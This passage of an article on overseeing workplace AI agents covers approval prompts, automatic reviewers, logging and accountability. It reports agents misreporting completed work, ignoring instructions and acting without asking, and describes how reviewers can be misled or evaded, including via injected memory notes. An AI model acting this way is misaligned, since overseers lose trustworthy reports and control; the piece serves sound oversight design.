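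An administrator's simplest control is to opt the workspace out of dots. In workspaces that keep them, OpenAI limits each member to one personal dot.

OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview* (2026) describes more detailed controls, but they are for agents that teams share. OpenAI wrote it in April, five months before launching dots, so an employer should confirm that a control applies to dots before relying on it.

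An administrator decides which apps workspace agents can use and, where the app allows it, whether the agents can write as well as read. Administrators can also restrict the values that an action accepts, so a company could let agents send mail only to addresses at its own domain. The restriction would hold even if the model misunderstood its instructions, because the software would reject the request.

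By default, a person must approve any action that changes something in another system. However, the employee who builds the agent can alter that setting, and may do so if they get tired of the requirement.

Administrators can also export logs. Each file covers about ten minutes, and OpenAI aims to log 99% of events within half an hour. This is fast enough to catch an agent that has been emailing customers wrong prices all afternoon, but not to stop the first emails from reaching them.

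### The case for approval prompts

The person answering an approval prompt may know things that aren't in any system, such as the design firm's phone call with its customer. A second model reading the same mailbox would have had no reason to stop the reminder.

An approval prompt that the harness enforces would have saved Summer Yue's email. It also has a safe default, because nothing happens if the user doesn't answer. When the user approves an action, the employer has a record of who allowed what, which makes attribution easier.

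The wording of an approval request affects whether the user can check it. SpaceXSI suggests that users tell a Grok Bot to show the current value, the proposed value and the expected impact before it changes a budget. It also advises against approving any action whose target or effect the user can't identify. A request to "update supplier record" fails that test, because the user can't check the change without details such as the old and new bank account numbers.

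### What people do with repeated prompts

The best available evidence about prompt fatigue comes from coding. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes how people at OpenAI used Codex, the company's coding agent. In its default mode, Codex works freely inside a sandbox, a restricted part of the computer where it can edit certain files and run local commands. It has to ask before doing anything outside the sandbox, even contacting a website or running a short script.

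Some users responded by switching to Full Access mode, which removes the restrictions. A "sizable minority" told Codex to allow every command that began with "python". Python is a general programming language, so these commands can do almost anything, including delete files. One user had set Codex to always allow a command that starts another copy of Codex in "yolo" mode, which skips approvals. Trębacz and colleagues also describe users who approve commands without fully understanding them, because they lack expertise or have grown tired of reviewing.

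In *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, Gomes and McPeak report the same problem at Cursor, the company that runs Grok Bot's computers. They write that people stop reading carefully after enough repeated prompts.

Both companies offer an automatic alternative to prompts, so they have a reason to emphasise the weaknesses of asking. Neither account measures how many prompts people approve unread. It's also unclear how well the findings apply to office work. An accounts clerk may check a €20,000 payment more carefully than a programmer checks a routine script. But the examples from OpenAI are hard to dismiss, because these users worked at an AI company and still turned off the protection when it got in their way.

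### Eleven harmful actions in 11,000 prompts

When an agent asks for approval, much depends on the user's attention. Suppose an accounts clerk's agent asks 50 times a day, or 11,000 times over 220 working days, and 11 of the proposed actions would do harm, such as paying the wrong supplier or attaching a salary file to a customer's email.

The clerk reads a tenth of the prompts carefully and approves the rest at a glance. When she reads carefully, she catches 80% of the harmful actions. The number she can expect to stop in a year is

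11 × 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.88

She therefore stops about one harmful action and approves about ten. The log records her approval of all ten, although she read hardly any of them carefully.

Her employer could tell her to read every prompt. At 30 seconds each, that would take about 92 hours a year, or more than 11 working days. She might reasonably conclude that she could do some of the tasks faster herself.

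Now suppose that the agent asks only about consequential actions, such as payments, messages to outsiders and permanent deletions. This reduces the prompts to two a day, or 440 a year. With so few, the clerk reads 90% of them carefully. If all 11 harmful actions are among the 440, she can expect to stop

11 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 7.92

or about eight of them, for a little over three hours of careful reading a year.

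The improvement comes entirely from the clerk reading a larger share of the prompts. If she still reads only a tenth of them, she stops 0.88 harmful actions, the same as before. Asking less often saves her time either way, but it makes the company safer only if she uses some of that time to read the remaining prompts.

The software can also sort actions incorrectly. If it classes four of the harmful actions as routine and carries them out without asking, the clerk sees seven harmful actions and stops about five of them.

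| What the agent asks about | Prompts a year | Harmful actions the clerk sees | Share she reads carefully | Harmful actions stopped | Harmful actions that go ahead |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Every action | 11,000 | 11 | 10% | 0.9 | 10.1 |
| Consequential actions | 440 | 11 | 90% | 7.9 | 3.1 |
| Consequential actions, but she reads no more carefully | 440 | 11 | 10% | 0.9 | 10.1 |
| Consequential actions, with four sorted wrongly | 440 | 7 | 90% | 5.0 | 6.0 |

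With these numbers, asking selectively works better than asking about everything, even if the software sorts actions poorly. It needs to show the clerk only two of the 11 harmful actions to do better than 0.88. But the calculation counts every harm equally. If the software treats a change to a supplier's bank details as ordinary data entry, that one mistake could cost more than the other ten combined, and nobody would have had a chance to refuse it.

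The calculation also assumes that the clerk is as likely to read a harmful prompt as a harmless one. She would be more likely to read a harmful one if a strange account number caught her eye, and less likely if an attacker had used prompt injection to make the request look routine.

### Letting a second model decide

An automatic reviewer is a separate AI model that allows an agent's proposed action, refuses it or refers it to a person. It can examine the 11,000th request as closely as the first.

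OpenAI introduced a reviewer for Codex in April 2026. When Codex wants to act outside its sandbox, the reviewer considers the user's request, the surrounding context, the security policy and the action's likely effect. Trębacz and colleagues explain that the reviewer should be a separate model call because the main agent has to finish the task, which puts it under pressure to treat a restriction as an obstacle. The reviewer only has to decide whether the action should run.

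Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the effect with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use. Codex carried out 9,280 inside the sandbox, where it needed no approval. The reviewer allowed 713 of the other 720 and refused seven. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the refusals and stopped to ask the user after the other three. In manual mode, all 720 would have interrupted someone. Across OpenAI's internal use, sessions stopped for human approval about 200 times less often than in manual mode.

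Dangerous requests are rare in OpenAI's own traffic, so the company had to create cases to test whether the reviewer stops harmful actions. The reviewer refused 90.3% of synthetic cases in which an agent went too far, for example by weakening security or doing something irreversible. It refused 99.3% of synthetic prompt injection cases that involved running outside code, revealing secrets or uploading data. That figure fell to 90.2% when the test also included destructive deletions and data tampering. According to Trębacz and colleagues, the reviewer mostly allowed the additional cases because they weren't serious enough to block, and researchers often agreed.

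If the 90.3% rate held for the clerk's agent, the reviewer would stop about ten of the 11 harmful actions, compared with her 0.88. But nobody has shown that the rate applies to invoices and customer email. A reviewer can recognise that uploading a password file is dangerous without further context, while judging an invoice may require knowing what a customer's finance manager said on the phone. The clerk could also expect more interruptions than a programmer, because much office work has no equivalent of a sandbox. Codex can rewrite a file several times before anyone else uses it, but an email affects its recipient as soon as it arrives.

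When Codex operates other applications through the screen, requests for access to an app still go to the user rather than to the reviewer, according to OpenAI's *Auto-review*. Operating other applications is also the part of Codex that most resembles a personal agent. For the persistent agents it runs internally, OpenAI combines automatic review with sandboxing, agent identities and monitoring.

Trębacz and colleagues warn that the reviewer does not guarantee security. Testers at OpenAI found ways to mislead it into approving commands. It also never sees what Codex does inside the sandbox, and a model deliberately hiding its purpose could make a harmful request look harmless.

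### What Grok Bot's reviewer leaves out

Grok Bot's Auto Review covers work closer to the clerk's. It checks risky actions before they run, including commands, calls to connected apps and actions on the hosted computer's screen. It also checks changes to routines and handoffs from a Bot to another agent. It can allow the action, deny it or require the user's approval.

Users can adjust it with two kinds of personal rule. An "Ask first" rule always stops a matching action, so a user could require approval for every external email. An "Allow automatically" rule lets a matching action proceed only if the reviewer finds no other reason to stop it. This is safer than the broad "python" rules at OpenAI because the reviewer still checks the action. If the rules conflict, "Ask first" takes precedence.

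Enterprise administrators can add rules for the whole team and prevent members from turning off Auto Review. If they don't prevent this, an employee who finds the reviewer irritating can turn it off, much as some Codex users chose Full Access.

SpaceXSI acknowledges that Auto Review doesn't check every side effect. The two exceptions it names are memory writes, in which a Bot stores something for later, and most changes to settings. Suppose that a fraudulent email leads a Bot to store a note that a supplier's new bank details are "confirmed by phone". Auto Review doesn't check the note. It does check the payment a month later, but by then the Bot may present the new account as already verified. The user who gets the prompt could also mistakenly believe that somebody had verified the account.

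A separate control covers commands on the employee's own computer. By default, the employee sees the exact text of each command and chooses whether to allow it. SpaceXSI recommends setting this control to "Never allow" unless there is a specific reason for a Bot to work with local files. For the hosted computer, it advises employers to combine Auto Review with controls that don't depend on a model's judgment, such as limits on which sites a Bot can reach.

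### Problems that a prompt doesn't reveal

Much of what users dislike about agents would never appear in an approval prompt. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) studied what they call agentic delegation failures, in which an agent carries out a task differently than its user expected. They collected 163,487 posts written between January 2025 and June 2026 in eight Reddit communities. They excluded general complaints and cases where the agent wasn't capable of the work.

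They developed 23 categories of failure by hand and with a language model's help, then used the model to search all the posts. It found 6,623 failures in 4,367 posts. In a check against human judgments on 95 posts, the model had a precision of 0.95, meaning it was usually right when it reported a failure. But its recall was 0.66, so it missed about a third of the failures that people found.

The posts give some support to approval prompts. Users reported 276 cases in which an agent took a consequential step without asking, and 81 in which it asked unnecessarily. But people may be more likely to post about a deleted folder than about an annoying question, so the counts don't show how often each happens.

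Approving a plan protects users less than it appears to. In 11.5% of the reported failures, the agent departed from the expected course of work, often a plan that the user had seen or agreed to. In another 13%, it ignored an explicit instruction. Users also can't always rely on the agent's own report afterwards, because in 10.3% of the failures the agent misreported what it had done. One agent reported that it had updated all 15 files, but the user learned that it had left one unfinished.

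In the most common category, at 15.4%, an agent kept running without making progress. There may be no harmful action to refuse in these cases, so a limit on time or spending would help more than asking for approval. When OpenAI published its guide to workspace agents in April, it offered spending controls for workspaces and roles but no separate cap or alert for an individual agent.

Mittal and colleagues then surveyed 73 experienced users in July and August 2026. Each read short scenarios based on the Reddit posts, covering five of the 23 categories. They said whether they had experienced each kind of failure, and rated how serious it was and how easy it would be to notice. Between 14 and 17 people rated each category.

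The failures they considered most severe were also the ones they thought hardest to notice, which is a problem for any system that relies on users to catch the worst mistakes. Of 14 people asked about an agent exposing information, only one reported experiencing it, whereas 15 of 17 had seen an agent defer to them against the evidence. The first number may be too low, because someone who never noticed a leak would say it had never happened.

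The participants' memories were also unreliable. Before seeing the scenarios, they were asked to describe a time when an agent failed to meet their expectations, and only 36 of the 73 described a specific delegation failure. Nobody mentioned excessive flattery or apology, although 13 of the 16 people who later read about it had experienced it. An employer that asks staff "Has your agent done anything wrong?" will probably get an incomplete answer, and should learn more by describing particular failures to them.

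The survey measured opinions about written scenarios and didn't test whether people would notice a real failure. About three quarters of the participants worked in software engineering or research, and much of the Reddit material was about coding, so clerks and sales staff might notice different things.

People are nevertheless handing over more work. Mittal and colleagues cite an Anthropic analysis of its coding agent, Claude Code, in which users delegated a task in 27% of interactions in January 2025 and 39% that August. The figures cover only coding and don't show how closely users supervised the work. One Reddit user in the study complained that "babysitting" the agent took several times longer than doing the job alone.

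### Setting limits beforehand

The alternative is to put more of that effort in before the agent starts. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that manages a research leader's correspondence. It answers routine messages, schedules meetings and declines unimportant requests, handling dozens of items an hour. Approving every reply would take up the time she hoped to save, but if she only reviewed general patterns from time to time, she would discover some problems after they had done damage.

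Baum and colleagues propose that she exercise anticipatory oversight, shaping the agent's behaviour before it acts. She writes a "normative agenda" containing rules, constraints, values and the conditions under which the agent must consult her. For example, she might forbid it to discuss unpublished results with journalists and require it to pass on any message from a student in difficulty. The agent works within those limits. Afterwards she inspects its logs and the reasons it gave, and revises the agenda.

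The research leader has to write down things that a human secretary would learn on the job, such as that an old collaborator deserves a warmer refusal than a conference organiser. Baum and colleagues distinguish between proximal reasons, which concern the immediate action, and distal reasons, which are broader plans and values. Their example is a self-driving car that brakes and merges correctly but fails to follow the driver's plan to get home safely rather than quickly. The research leader's agent could likewise write polite, accurate refusals and still damage her group's relationships.

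This approach still uses approval prompts, but the agenda specifies when the agent must ask. In the clerk's example, the user would decide in advance what is consequential, instead of judging 50 requests a day as they arrive.

It also changes what the user has to answer for. Baum and colleagues argue that the person who sets the agenda should be answerable for what the agent does, even if she wasn't at fault, because she could have taken precautions. They mean moral rather than legal responsibility, though they say their approach is arguably in line with the EU AI Act's requirement for human oversight. Their argument is easiest to accept when one person chooses the agent and writes its rules. At work, the employer may choose the product, an administrator may set the defaults and the employee may add a few preferences.

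The paper is a philosophical argument and doesn't test whether people can write good agendas. Baum and colleagues identify four ways an agenda can fail: the user may specify the wrong thing, the system may translate it badly, the agent may not comply, or the inspection may miss the problem. The Reddit posts suggest that compliance is a real difficulty, since one of the most common complaints was that an agent ignored an explicit instruction. An employer should therefore enforce the most important limits in software where it can, rather than only giving them to the model as text.

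Specifying when an agent must ask for approval is also difficult. The design firm's employee could have prevented the bad reminder by requiring the agent to ask before naming a payment date. But few people would think of that rule until an agent had embarrassed them, which is why the later inspection matters.

### Delayed sending and actions that can be undone

An employer can also delay the agent's emails to give people more time to catch a mistake. Each email goes out after a set period unless someone cancels it, whereas an approval prompt holds the email until someone agrees to send it.

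The length of the delay matters. The design firm's reminder went out at 11:40 p.m., so a ten-minute delay would have achieved nothing, but holding it until 10 a.m. would have given the employee time to see it. An hour's delay could still help when nobody is at their desk, if a monitoring system checks the logs. Most workspace agent events should reach OpenAI's logs within half an hour, so such a system could in principle cancel the message before it was sent.

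Delays don't solve the attention problem. If 50 messages are waiting every morning, the clerk will probably only glance at those too. Delays also cause harm when a customer needs an answer immediately.

People have even longer to catch a mistake when the agent's action can be reversed. An agent can move a file to the trash instead of erasing it, or save the old version of a customer record before changing it. This protects against mistakes that nobody predicted, but only if someone notices them before the backup expires. A backup also can't undo a disclosure, such as a salary list sent to an outsider. OpenAI lets the builder of a workspace agent republish an earlier version, but this doesn't by itself repair the records that the faulty version changed. OpenAI advises administrators to decide how they will handle rollback and incidents before they widely deploy agents that write to other systems.

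| Control | If the user does nothing | Most useful for | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval prompt | The action waits | Rare actions with serious effects | People approve without reading |
| Automatic review | The reviewer decides, or refers the action to the user | Frequent actions with recognisable risks | The reviewer lacks facts that only people know |
| Delayed sending | The message goes out | Ordinary messages that aren't urgent | Nobody may look in time |
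| Reversible action | The change stays until someone undoes it | Edits, filing and deletions | Some effects are permanent, and others go unnoticed |

These controls work best together because they fail for different reasons. The clerk's agent could file documents and edit records freely if the system kept old versions. The system could hold her routine customer emails for an hour before sending them, and an automatic reviewer could check everything the agent did, including what it stored in memory if the product allowed that. The employer could then reserve approval prompts for actions such as paying a new supplier or changing an existing supplier's bank details, so the clerk would have few enough to read each one properly.

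## The "AI employee" experiment and who answers inside the company

Even a clerk with only a few approval prompts to read has to feel that reading them is her job. An employer may weaken that feeling by presenting the agent as a colleague. In 2026 several outlets reported that people caught 18% fewer errors when they believed an "AI employee" rather than an AI tool had done the work. The figure comes from a real experiment, but the effect appeared only among managers whose companies already listed AI agents on their organisation charts.

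### Reviewing the work of ALEX-3

Wiles, Hsu and colleagues surveyed 1,261 managers, directors and executives in human resources and finance for *Putting AI on the Org Chart* (2026). Wiles works at Boston University, and her co-authors work for the research institute of the consulting firm BCG. Of the managers, 31% said their leadership presents AI as a teammate or employee, and 23% said their company puts AI agents on its organisation or workflow charts.

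About a week later, 857 of them returned for the experiment. The researchers excluded 44 who failed an attention check, which left 813. Each manager had 20 minutes to review up to five documents with planted errors. The finance managers reviewed budgets and the others reviewed job descriptions.

Only the introduction differed between groups. One group read that they had used an AI tool to draft the documents. The second read that the drafts came from ALEX-3, "your AI employee", which had joined their team as a direct report six months earlier and appeared on the organisation chart. The third read that the drafts came from a human called Alex in the same position.

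The researchers combined each manager's precision (the share of flags that were right) and recall (the share of errors caught) in one score:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

If a manager flags ten passages, seven of them correctly, and the documents contain 20 errors, precision is 0.7, recall is 0.35 and the F1 score is about 0.47.

The managers could then ask for a second reviewer. Almost all did when asking carried no penalty, so the researchers relied on a version in which it could gain or lose them reward tickets. A manager who asked for help gained three tickets if they had caught fewer than half the errors, but lost three if they had caught more than half. Finally, the managers divided 100 points of responsibility for the documents among themselves, their team, the company's leadership and the AI system.

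The table shows how each result changed when the author was an AI employee instead of an AI tool. The tool group's average is in brackets.

| Measure | All managers | No agents on the company's chart | Agents on the company's chart |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| F1 score | −0.004 (0.48) | +0.015 (0.49) | −0.069 (0.44) |
| Asked for a second reviewer, in percentage points | +2.6 (46%) | −3.1 (45%) | +22.1 (50%) |
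| Responsibility the manager accepted, in points | −1.7 (59) | +0.5 (62) | −9.3 (51) |
| Responsibility assigned to the AI, in points | +3.2 (14) | +1.7 (12) | +8.4 (19) |

Across all managers, none of the differences in the main results was large enough to rule out chance. In companies with AI agents on the org chart, the F1 score fell by about 16%. Managers there caught roughly 30 of every 100 errors when ALEX-3 was the author and 37 when it was a tool. They did not become less careful with the human Alex, so the word "employee" alone doesn't explain the drop.

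The requests for a second reviewer matched the managers' performance better in this subgroup than elsewhere. Managers who had missed most of the errors were right to ask for help, though reading more carefully in the first place would have taken less work. The requests still look like buck-passing, and Matthew Kropp, one of the researchers, described them that way to Fortune (2026).

### How 16% became 18%

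The larger number, 18%, comes from a May article for the Harvard Business Review. BCG's summary, *Why You Shouldn’t Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (Kropp, Bedard and colleagues, 2026), gives the figure without mentioning that it applies to a subgroup. The 18% may refer to recall, which fell by about 19% in the March draft of the study, while the 16% refers to the F1 score. *Should you give your AI agent a name or the blame* (Smith, 2026) repeated the 18% in November, again without mentioning the subgroup, and misreported the drop of nine percentage points in personal responsibility as nine per cent. *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee* (Dunham, 2026) covered the July version of the study more carefully and reported that the label barely mattered for most managers.

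The subgroup result is less certain than the headlines suggest. If 23% of the 813 managers belonged to the subgroup, each of the three groups contained only about 60 of them. The evidence for the shift in responsibility is weaker than the evidence for missed errors, because the difference between the two kinds of company passed only a looser statistical test. The researchers also did not decide which companies put agents on their charts, so some other difference between the companies might explain the pattern. They checked company size, the technology industry and daily use of AI, and found that none of these explained it.

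The introductions also differed in more than the label. Managers in the tool group had "recently started using" the tool, while ALEX-3 had been on the team for six months. A manager might reasonably check a new tool more closely than a familiar one, whatever the company calls it.

### What this means for personal agents

The experiment suggests that people may check an AI agent's drafts less carefully, and feel less responsible for them, when their company officially treats AI as a colleague. Employers therefore can't assume that an approval prompt protects them equally well no matter how they describe the agent.

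The experiment doesn't show how people supervise an agent that acts for them. The managers reviewed documents in one short session, and nothing went out to a customer. They knew the documents were waiting for review, while a personal agent may interrupt its user in the middle of other work. ALEX-3 was also a subordinate with its own job, whereas a dot works as an extension of its user. Wiles told Dunham she would probably read an email drafted by ChatGPT before sending it because it has her name at the bottom. By that reasoning, people might check a personal agent's work more carefully than ALEX-3's. But a user who gives an agent a name and a job, as Grok Bot allows, may come to see it as a colleague, and nobody has tested which effect is stronger.

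The label had no clear effect on whether managers wanted to adopt AI or spend time learning to use it.

### Agents as staff

Some management writers nevertheless recommend treating agents much like employees. In the Harvard Business Review article *Create an Onboarding Plan for AI Agents*, Fuller (2026) proposed giving agents defined roles, clear boundaries and regular evaluation. According to PYMNTS's *The Enterprise’s New Hire Is an AI Agent*, the framework gives each agent a human supervisor and a job description that states the limits of its authority and when it must ask a person. Each agent starts as something like an intern and gets more authority only after it has done well in real work. Reviews cover accuracy, reliability, timeliness and the results of the whole process.

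The best argument for this approach is that it has people who understand the work supervise the agent. A sales manager knows which customers will take offence at a blunt reminder, which an IT department can't tell from the agent's permission to email them. Managers also already know how to give a newcomer more authority gradually. An agent might draft replies for a month, then send routine ones, and only later handle complaints. *To Thrive in the AI Era, Companies Need Agent Managers* (Srinivasan and Wei, 2026) goes further and proposes a specialist role for overseeing how agents learn, perform and work with people.

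### Agents as software

The opposite view is that an agent is an application, however capable. GRC Report's *The “AI Employee” Is a Governance Failure Waiting to Happen*, an opinion article by a risk specialist, recommends keeping agents out of the personnel system. The company would list each agent in its software inventory with its purpose, model provider and data access. It would give the agent a least-privilege service account, log its actions and investigate the vendor before signing a contract. It wouldn't deploy an agent unless one named person answered for it.

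The article uses the 18% figure without saying that it applies only to a subgroup, but its main argument doesn't depend on the figure. A company can't discipline an agent as it would a careless employee, because an agent has no career or salary to lose. Software controls don't need such incentives to work.

This approach also handles updates better. If a vendor replaces the model behind an agent called Kevin, colleagues still see the same name and job title, but Kevin may now interpret price lists differently. A company that manages agents as software would test the new model, while a manager who waits for the next quarterly review might not discover a problem until Kevin has written to hundreds of customers.

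### The same controls under different names

In practice the two approaches overlap a good deal. A job description and a scope both limit what the agent may do, and a supervisor and an owner both answer for it. An internship resembles a staged release. Fuller keeps people responsible for oversight and risk, and GRC Report recommends defining how people must review an agent's output and then auditing whether they do.

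The two approaches also have to work together, because a job description doesn't block any action by itself and access controls don't check whether a quotation is good.

The main disagreement is over how to talk about agents. PYMNTS reports that the staff framework recommends giving each agent a clear name so employees can discuss what it does. "Quotation agent" would do that without implying, as "Kevin" might, that the agent is a colleague who will take the blame. Kropp doesn't want to ban agents from organisation charts, but told Fortune that employers should define the agents' roles clearly so people still take responsibility for their own mistakes.

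Personal agents make it harder to name an owner. A company can appoint the finance director to answer for one shared invoice agent. But if 300 employees each have their own agent, the obvious supervisor for each agent is its user, who may not have chosen the product or its default settings. Naming all 300 users as owners would give every agent in the company's inventory an owner, but it wouldn't give the users much control over their agents.

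### Singapore's division of duties

IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) spreads the duties more widely. IMDA, Singapore's regulator for information technology and media, launched the framework in January and revised it in May after feedback from more than 60 companies. Conventus Law classes it as non-binding guidance.

IMDA holds that the organisation deploying an agent, and the people who oversee it, remain accountable for what the agent does. IMDA suggests dividing the work within the organisation among four groups. Leaders decide what agents may be used for, limit their access to data and set the procedure for escalating problems. Product teams design and test the agents, monitor them and teach people to use them. Security teams set the minimum protections and look for weaknesses. Users follow the company's policies, attend training and report problems promptly.

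In return, the employer should tell users what the agent can do, what data it can reach, what they are responsible for and whom to contact if it malfunctions. IMDA also recommends training in common failures for employees who build agents into their work. It says employees should also practise essential tasks enough to do them by hand when an agent is unavailable.

The employer should use its contract with a vendor to settle who is responsible for security, data protection and performance. IMDA also advises asking for technical features such as a separate identity for each agent and logs of the tools it uses. If the vendor won't provide them, the employer should consider another product or keep the agent away from sensitive data. This is reasonable advice. A company with ten employees has little chance of renegotiating OpenAI's terms, but it can still decide not to connect its customer database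 to the agent.

The May version includes an example from Dayos, a company that sells automation software and uses an agent for its own IT requests. The agent handles the simplest 60% of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer. For another 30%, it proposes a repair that an engineer must approve. It doesn't touch the riskiest 10%, which include security changes. A reviewer checks a sample of the simple cases every two weeks. Dayos is describing its own product, but the example shows how a company can widen an agent's authority by type of task.

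IMDA also recommends monitoring the people who review agents' actions. In the May version, it suggests tracking how often reviewers reject or change a proposed action and how quickly they respond. A reviewer who approves everything within two seconds may not be reading, but a low rejection rate could also mean that the agent works well. An employer could test whether reviewers are reading by occasionally planting an obvious error, as Wiles and colleagues did in their documents.

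### Written permission for each deployment

The World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (2026), a playbook written with the consulting firm Capgemini, focuses on the moment an employer lets an agent start work. Its main tool is the Agent Capability and Authorization Profile (ACAP), a written authorisation for one agent system in one workflow. It records what the system may do, under which controls, who is accountable and when the authorisation is due for renewal.

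A company adopts an agent in three phases: design and assessment, preparation and deployment, and then monitoring and improvement. The agent can't enter the next phase until it meets requirements the company set in advance. Named people must define the agent's role, grant or extend its authority, accept the risk, supervise actions with serious effects and approve important changes. One person may do several of these jobs, but the "deployment owner" remains accountable for the agent's results in the workflow.

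The playbook compares only the structure of this process to taking on a new employee. An agent has no clear legal status, moral responsibility or reputation to protect, so the controls have to compensate for their absence.

The World Economic Forum proposes that an agent built by an employee should have a profile once it interacts with company systems, works across teams or takes actions with serious effects. A personal agent connected to a work mailbox would therefore need one. Writing 300 separate profiles would be impractical, so an employer would probably write one for each standard set-up. For example, all sales staff might use an agent that reads mail and drafts replies, and anyone who wanted theirs to send quotations would need further authorisation. The profiles would also let users easily check what the company had agreed to.

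### Three gaps in EqualAI's exercise

EqualAI's simulated crisis shows the problems these schemes are meant to prevent. Besides thin audit trails, Vogel describes vendor contracts that didn't specify who is responsible when an agent makes a mistake. The fictional company had also assumed that someone was overseeing the agent but hadn't assigned anyone to do it. The gaps were worst where the company had moved ahead before adequate precautions were in place.

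Each gap makes the others harder to fix. Without a record, the employer can't show that the vendor's software failed. If the contract doesn't cover such failures, the vendor has less reason to help look for the cause. If nobody oversees the agent, nobody is likely to notice either gap before a crisis. Vogel recommends deciding before deployment who will investigate an unauthorised action, who can stop the agent and how to compensate the people affected.

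The exercise is weak evidence of how common the gaps are, because the executives worked with an invented company that had too little AI governance. But they were senior people who develop and deploy agents, so their difficulties should worry an employer that has never rehearsed such a crisis.

### The wrong price

Suppose Marta sells office furniture and her agent answers routine enquiries. One night it offers a client 500 chairs at €138 each instead of €183, an error of €22,500. Whether the company must honour the offer depends on its liability to outsiders. Inside the company, somebody has to call the client in the morning, stop the agent sending more quotations and find out what happened. That should be the owner named in advance, or Marta's manager if nobody named one, whether or not that person caused the problem.

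Marta should answer for the error if the agent showed her the client, the quantity and the price, and she approved the message. She knows what the chairs cost, and the company relied on her to check. Her responsibility is much smaller if the prompt was "Send quotation?" and didn't include the price. If she connected a private agent against a rule she knew about, she should answer for breaking the rule even if every price was correct.

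If the manager let agents send quotations without approval so that clients would hear back overnight, he should answer for the mistake. He accepted the risk for the sake of speed, and Marta was asleep when the quotation went out. The same applies if the agent took the price from a list that the sales department had forgotten to update, since a new human colleague would probably have made the same mistake. The World Economic Forum's scheme treats a quotation as an action with serious effects, so someone should have given the agent explicit authority to make binding offers. If nobody did, the failure began before the agent wrote to the client.

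The IT department should answer if the manager asked for an agent that could only draft quotations and an administrator also gave it permission to send them. The department may share responsibility if it left a new product switched on by default without examining what the product could do. But it shouldn't answer for the price just because it connected the agent, since IT staff can't be expected to know what a chair costs.

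The vendor should answer if its software sent the message after Marta refused, or if an unannounced update made the agent read the wrong column of the price list. What the vendor owes depends largely on the contract, and if the contract doesn't cover the failure, the employer may get only an apology and a fix. The employer still has to explain why it let a product it couldn't inspect make offers to clients.

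Several of these may be true at once. The price list may have been out of date, the manager may have removed the approval prompt, and Marta may have ignored a complaint about an earlier quotation. To find out which are true, the employer needs the price list as it stood that night, the agent's permissions and a record of any approval. Without these records, it should be slow to blame the person whose name is on the email.

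### Disciplining the user

A good argument for holding Marta responsible in some form is that employees who can always blame the agent have little reason to check its work. Wiles told Dunham that every agent should have a human owner who answers for what it does wrong. A company can reasonably discipline an employee who chooses to switch off a required approval prompt or to hide the error once she discovers it.

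It is harder to justify disciplining Marta for approving one bad quotation among thousands of good ones. Suppose she and nine colleagues each approve 50 messages a day at a glance, and only her agent gets a price wrong. All ten behaved the same way, so disciplining only Marta would punish her for bad luck. If the manager expected 50 approvals a day on top of her normal work, he also helped create the habit of approving messages at a glance.

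*Delegation and Verification under AI* gives a theoretical reason to expect such habits. In its mathematical model, employers judge workers by results, while the effort of checking falls on the workers. A rational worker may therefore delegate too much and check too little, without being lazy or biased. Small differences in how well people can check the AI's work can also lead to very different behaviour. The model doesn't prove that Marta acted this way, but it suggests that a warning letter will change little if the company still doesn't allow her time for checking.

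A fair employer would therefore ask whether Marta knew that checking the price was her job, and whether she had the information and time to do it. It would also compare her case with that of a colleague who typed €138 by hand, who would probably get a correction and perhaps some training. If the company had listed her agent as a team member on the organisation chart, it would have less reason to be surprised that she treated the price as somebody else's work.

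The employer could also have noticed the habit before the error by following IMDA's suggestion to measure how long Marta spent on each approval. But a log that shows she approved a quotation in two seconds also shows when she was at her desk and how fast she worked all day.

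## Agent logs that also record the employee: the German case

Suppose Jana handles orders at a logistics company in Cologne that has given her an agent. At 7:40 on a Tuesday she asks it to move her three o'clock call because she has physiotherapy. Later she has it tone down an angry reply to her manager, but decides not to send it. Before going home she tells it to confirm delivery dates with customers "as discussed". At 23:10 the agent sends one of them confirmation of a date that the warehouse can't meet.

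To find out why, the company needs to know what Jana had discussed with the agent. But the same conversation also contains the angry reply and a mention of her physiotherapy, neither of which would appear in the mail server's log. Employees mention private matters in the same conversations where they give an agent instructions, and sometimes the agent needs this information to do its job.

### What each level of logging reveals

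An employer can log an agent's work at three levels of detail.

| Level | What it records | What it tells an investigator | What it reveals about Jana |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action metadata | Time, account, tool, outcome and any approval | The agent sent the message at 23:10 without asking her | Her working hours and how quickly she approves things |
| Action content | Messages, drafts, files opened and values changed | The agent used last month's delivery schedule | The reply to her manager that she never sent |
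| Conversation and memory | Her requests, the agent's answers and its stored notes | What "as discussed" referred to | Her physiotherapy and anything else she mentioned |

Metadata can usually settle whether Jana or the agent sent the message, but finding out on whose instruction generally requires the conversation.

Metadata can also reveal an employee's work habits. The accounts clerk who answers 50 approval prompts a day leaves 11,000 timestamps a year. Without reading anything she wrote, her manager could use them to work out when she starts, how long she takes for lunch and whether she slows down on Fridays.

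Filtering the conversations helps only a little. In October, SpaceXSI described an export of Grok Bot conversations that removed email addresses and known kinds of password, and warned that pattern matching can't catch every secret. It would miss a remark about physiotherapy, for example, because such remarks have no fixed format. The agent may also save the remark as a note in its memory, where it can outlast the conversation.

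### The works council's right to a say

German employees can elect a works council to represent them in dealings with their employer. Section 87(1) no. 6 of the Works Constitution Act gives the council a right of codetermination over "technical devices designed to monitor the behaviour or performance of the employees" (juris's English translation), which means the employer needs the council's agreement. If they don't agree, a conciliation committee decides, so the council can delay and shape a system but has no final veto.

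Noerr's *Can the works council act as an employer?* explains that, under the settled case law of the Federal Labour Court, a device counts as "designed" for monitoring even if it is merely suitable for that purpose. *Künstliche Intelligenz und Mitbestimmung* (Gehrmann, Holdampf-Wendel and colleagues, 2026), a guide from the industry association Bitkom, adds that the employer's intentions don't matter. Jana's company would therefore need the council's agreement even if it wanted the log only to investigate the agent's mistakes.

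The employer and the works council must reach an agreement before employees start using the system for real work. According to Covington's *Works Council Rights in AI Implementation Projects* (2026), a council can ask a labour court to stop a rollout or suspend a system that is already running. The right also covers systems introduced before the company had a council. These rules apply even if the vendor turns the agent on by default, so a German employer should keep a new agent switched off until it has an agreement.

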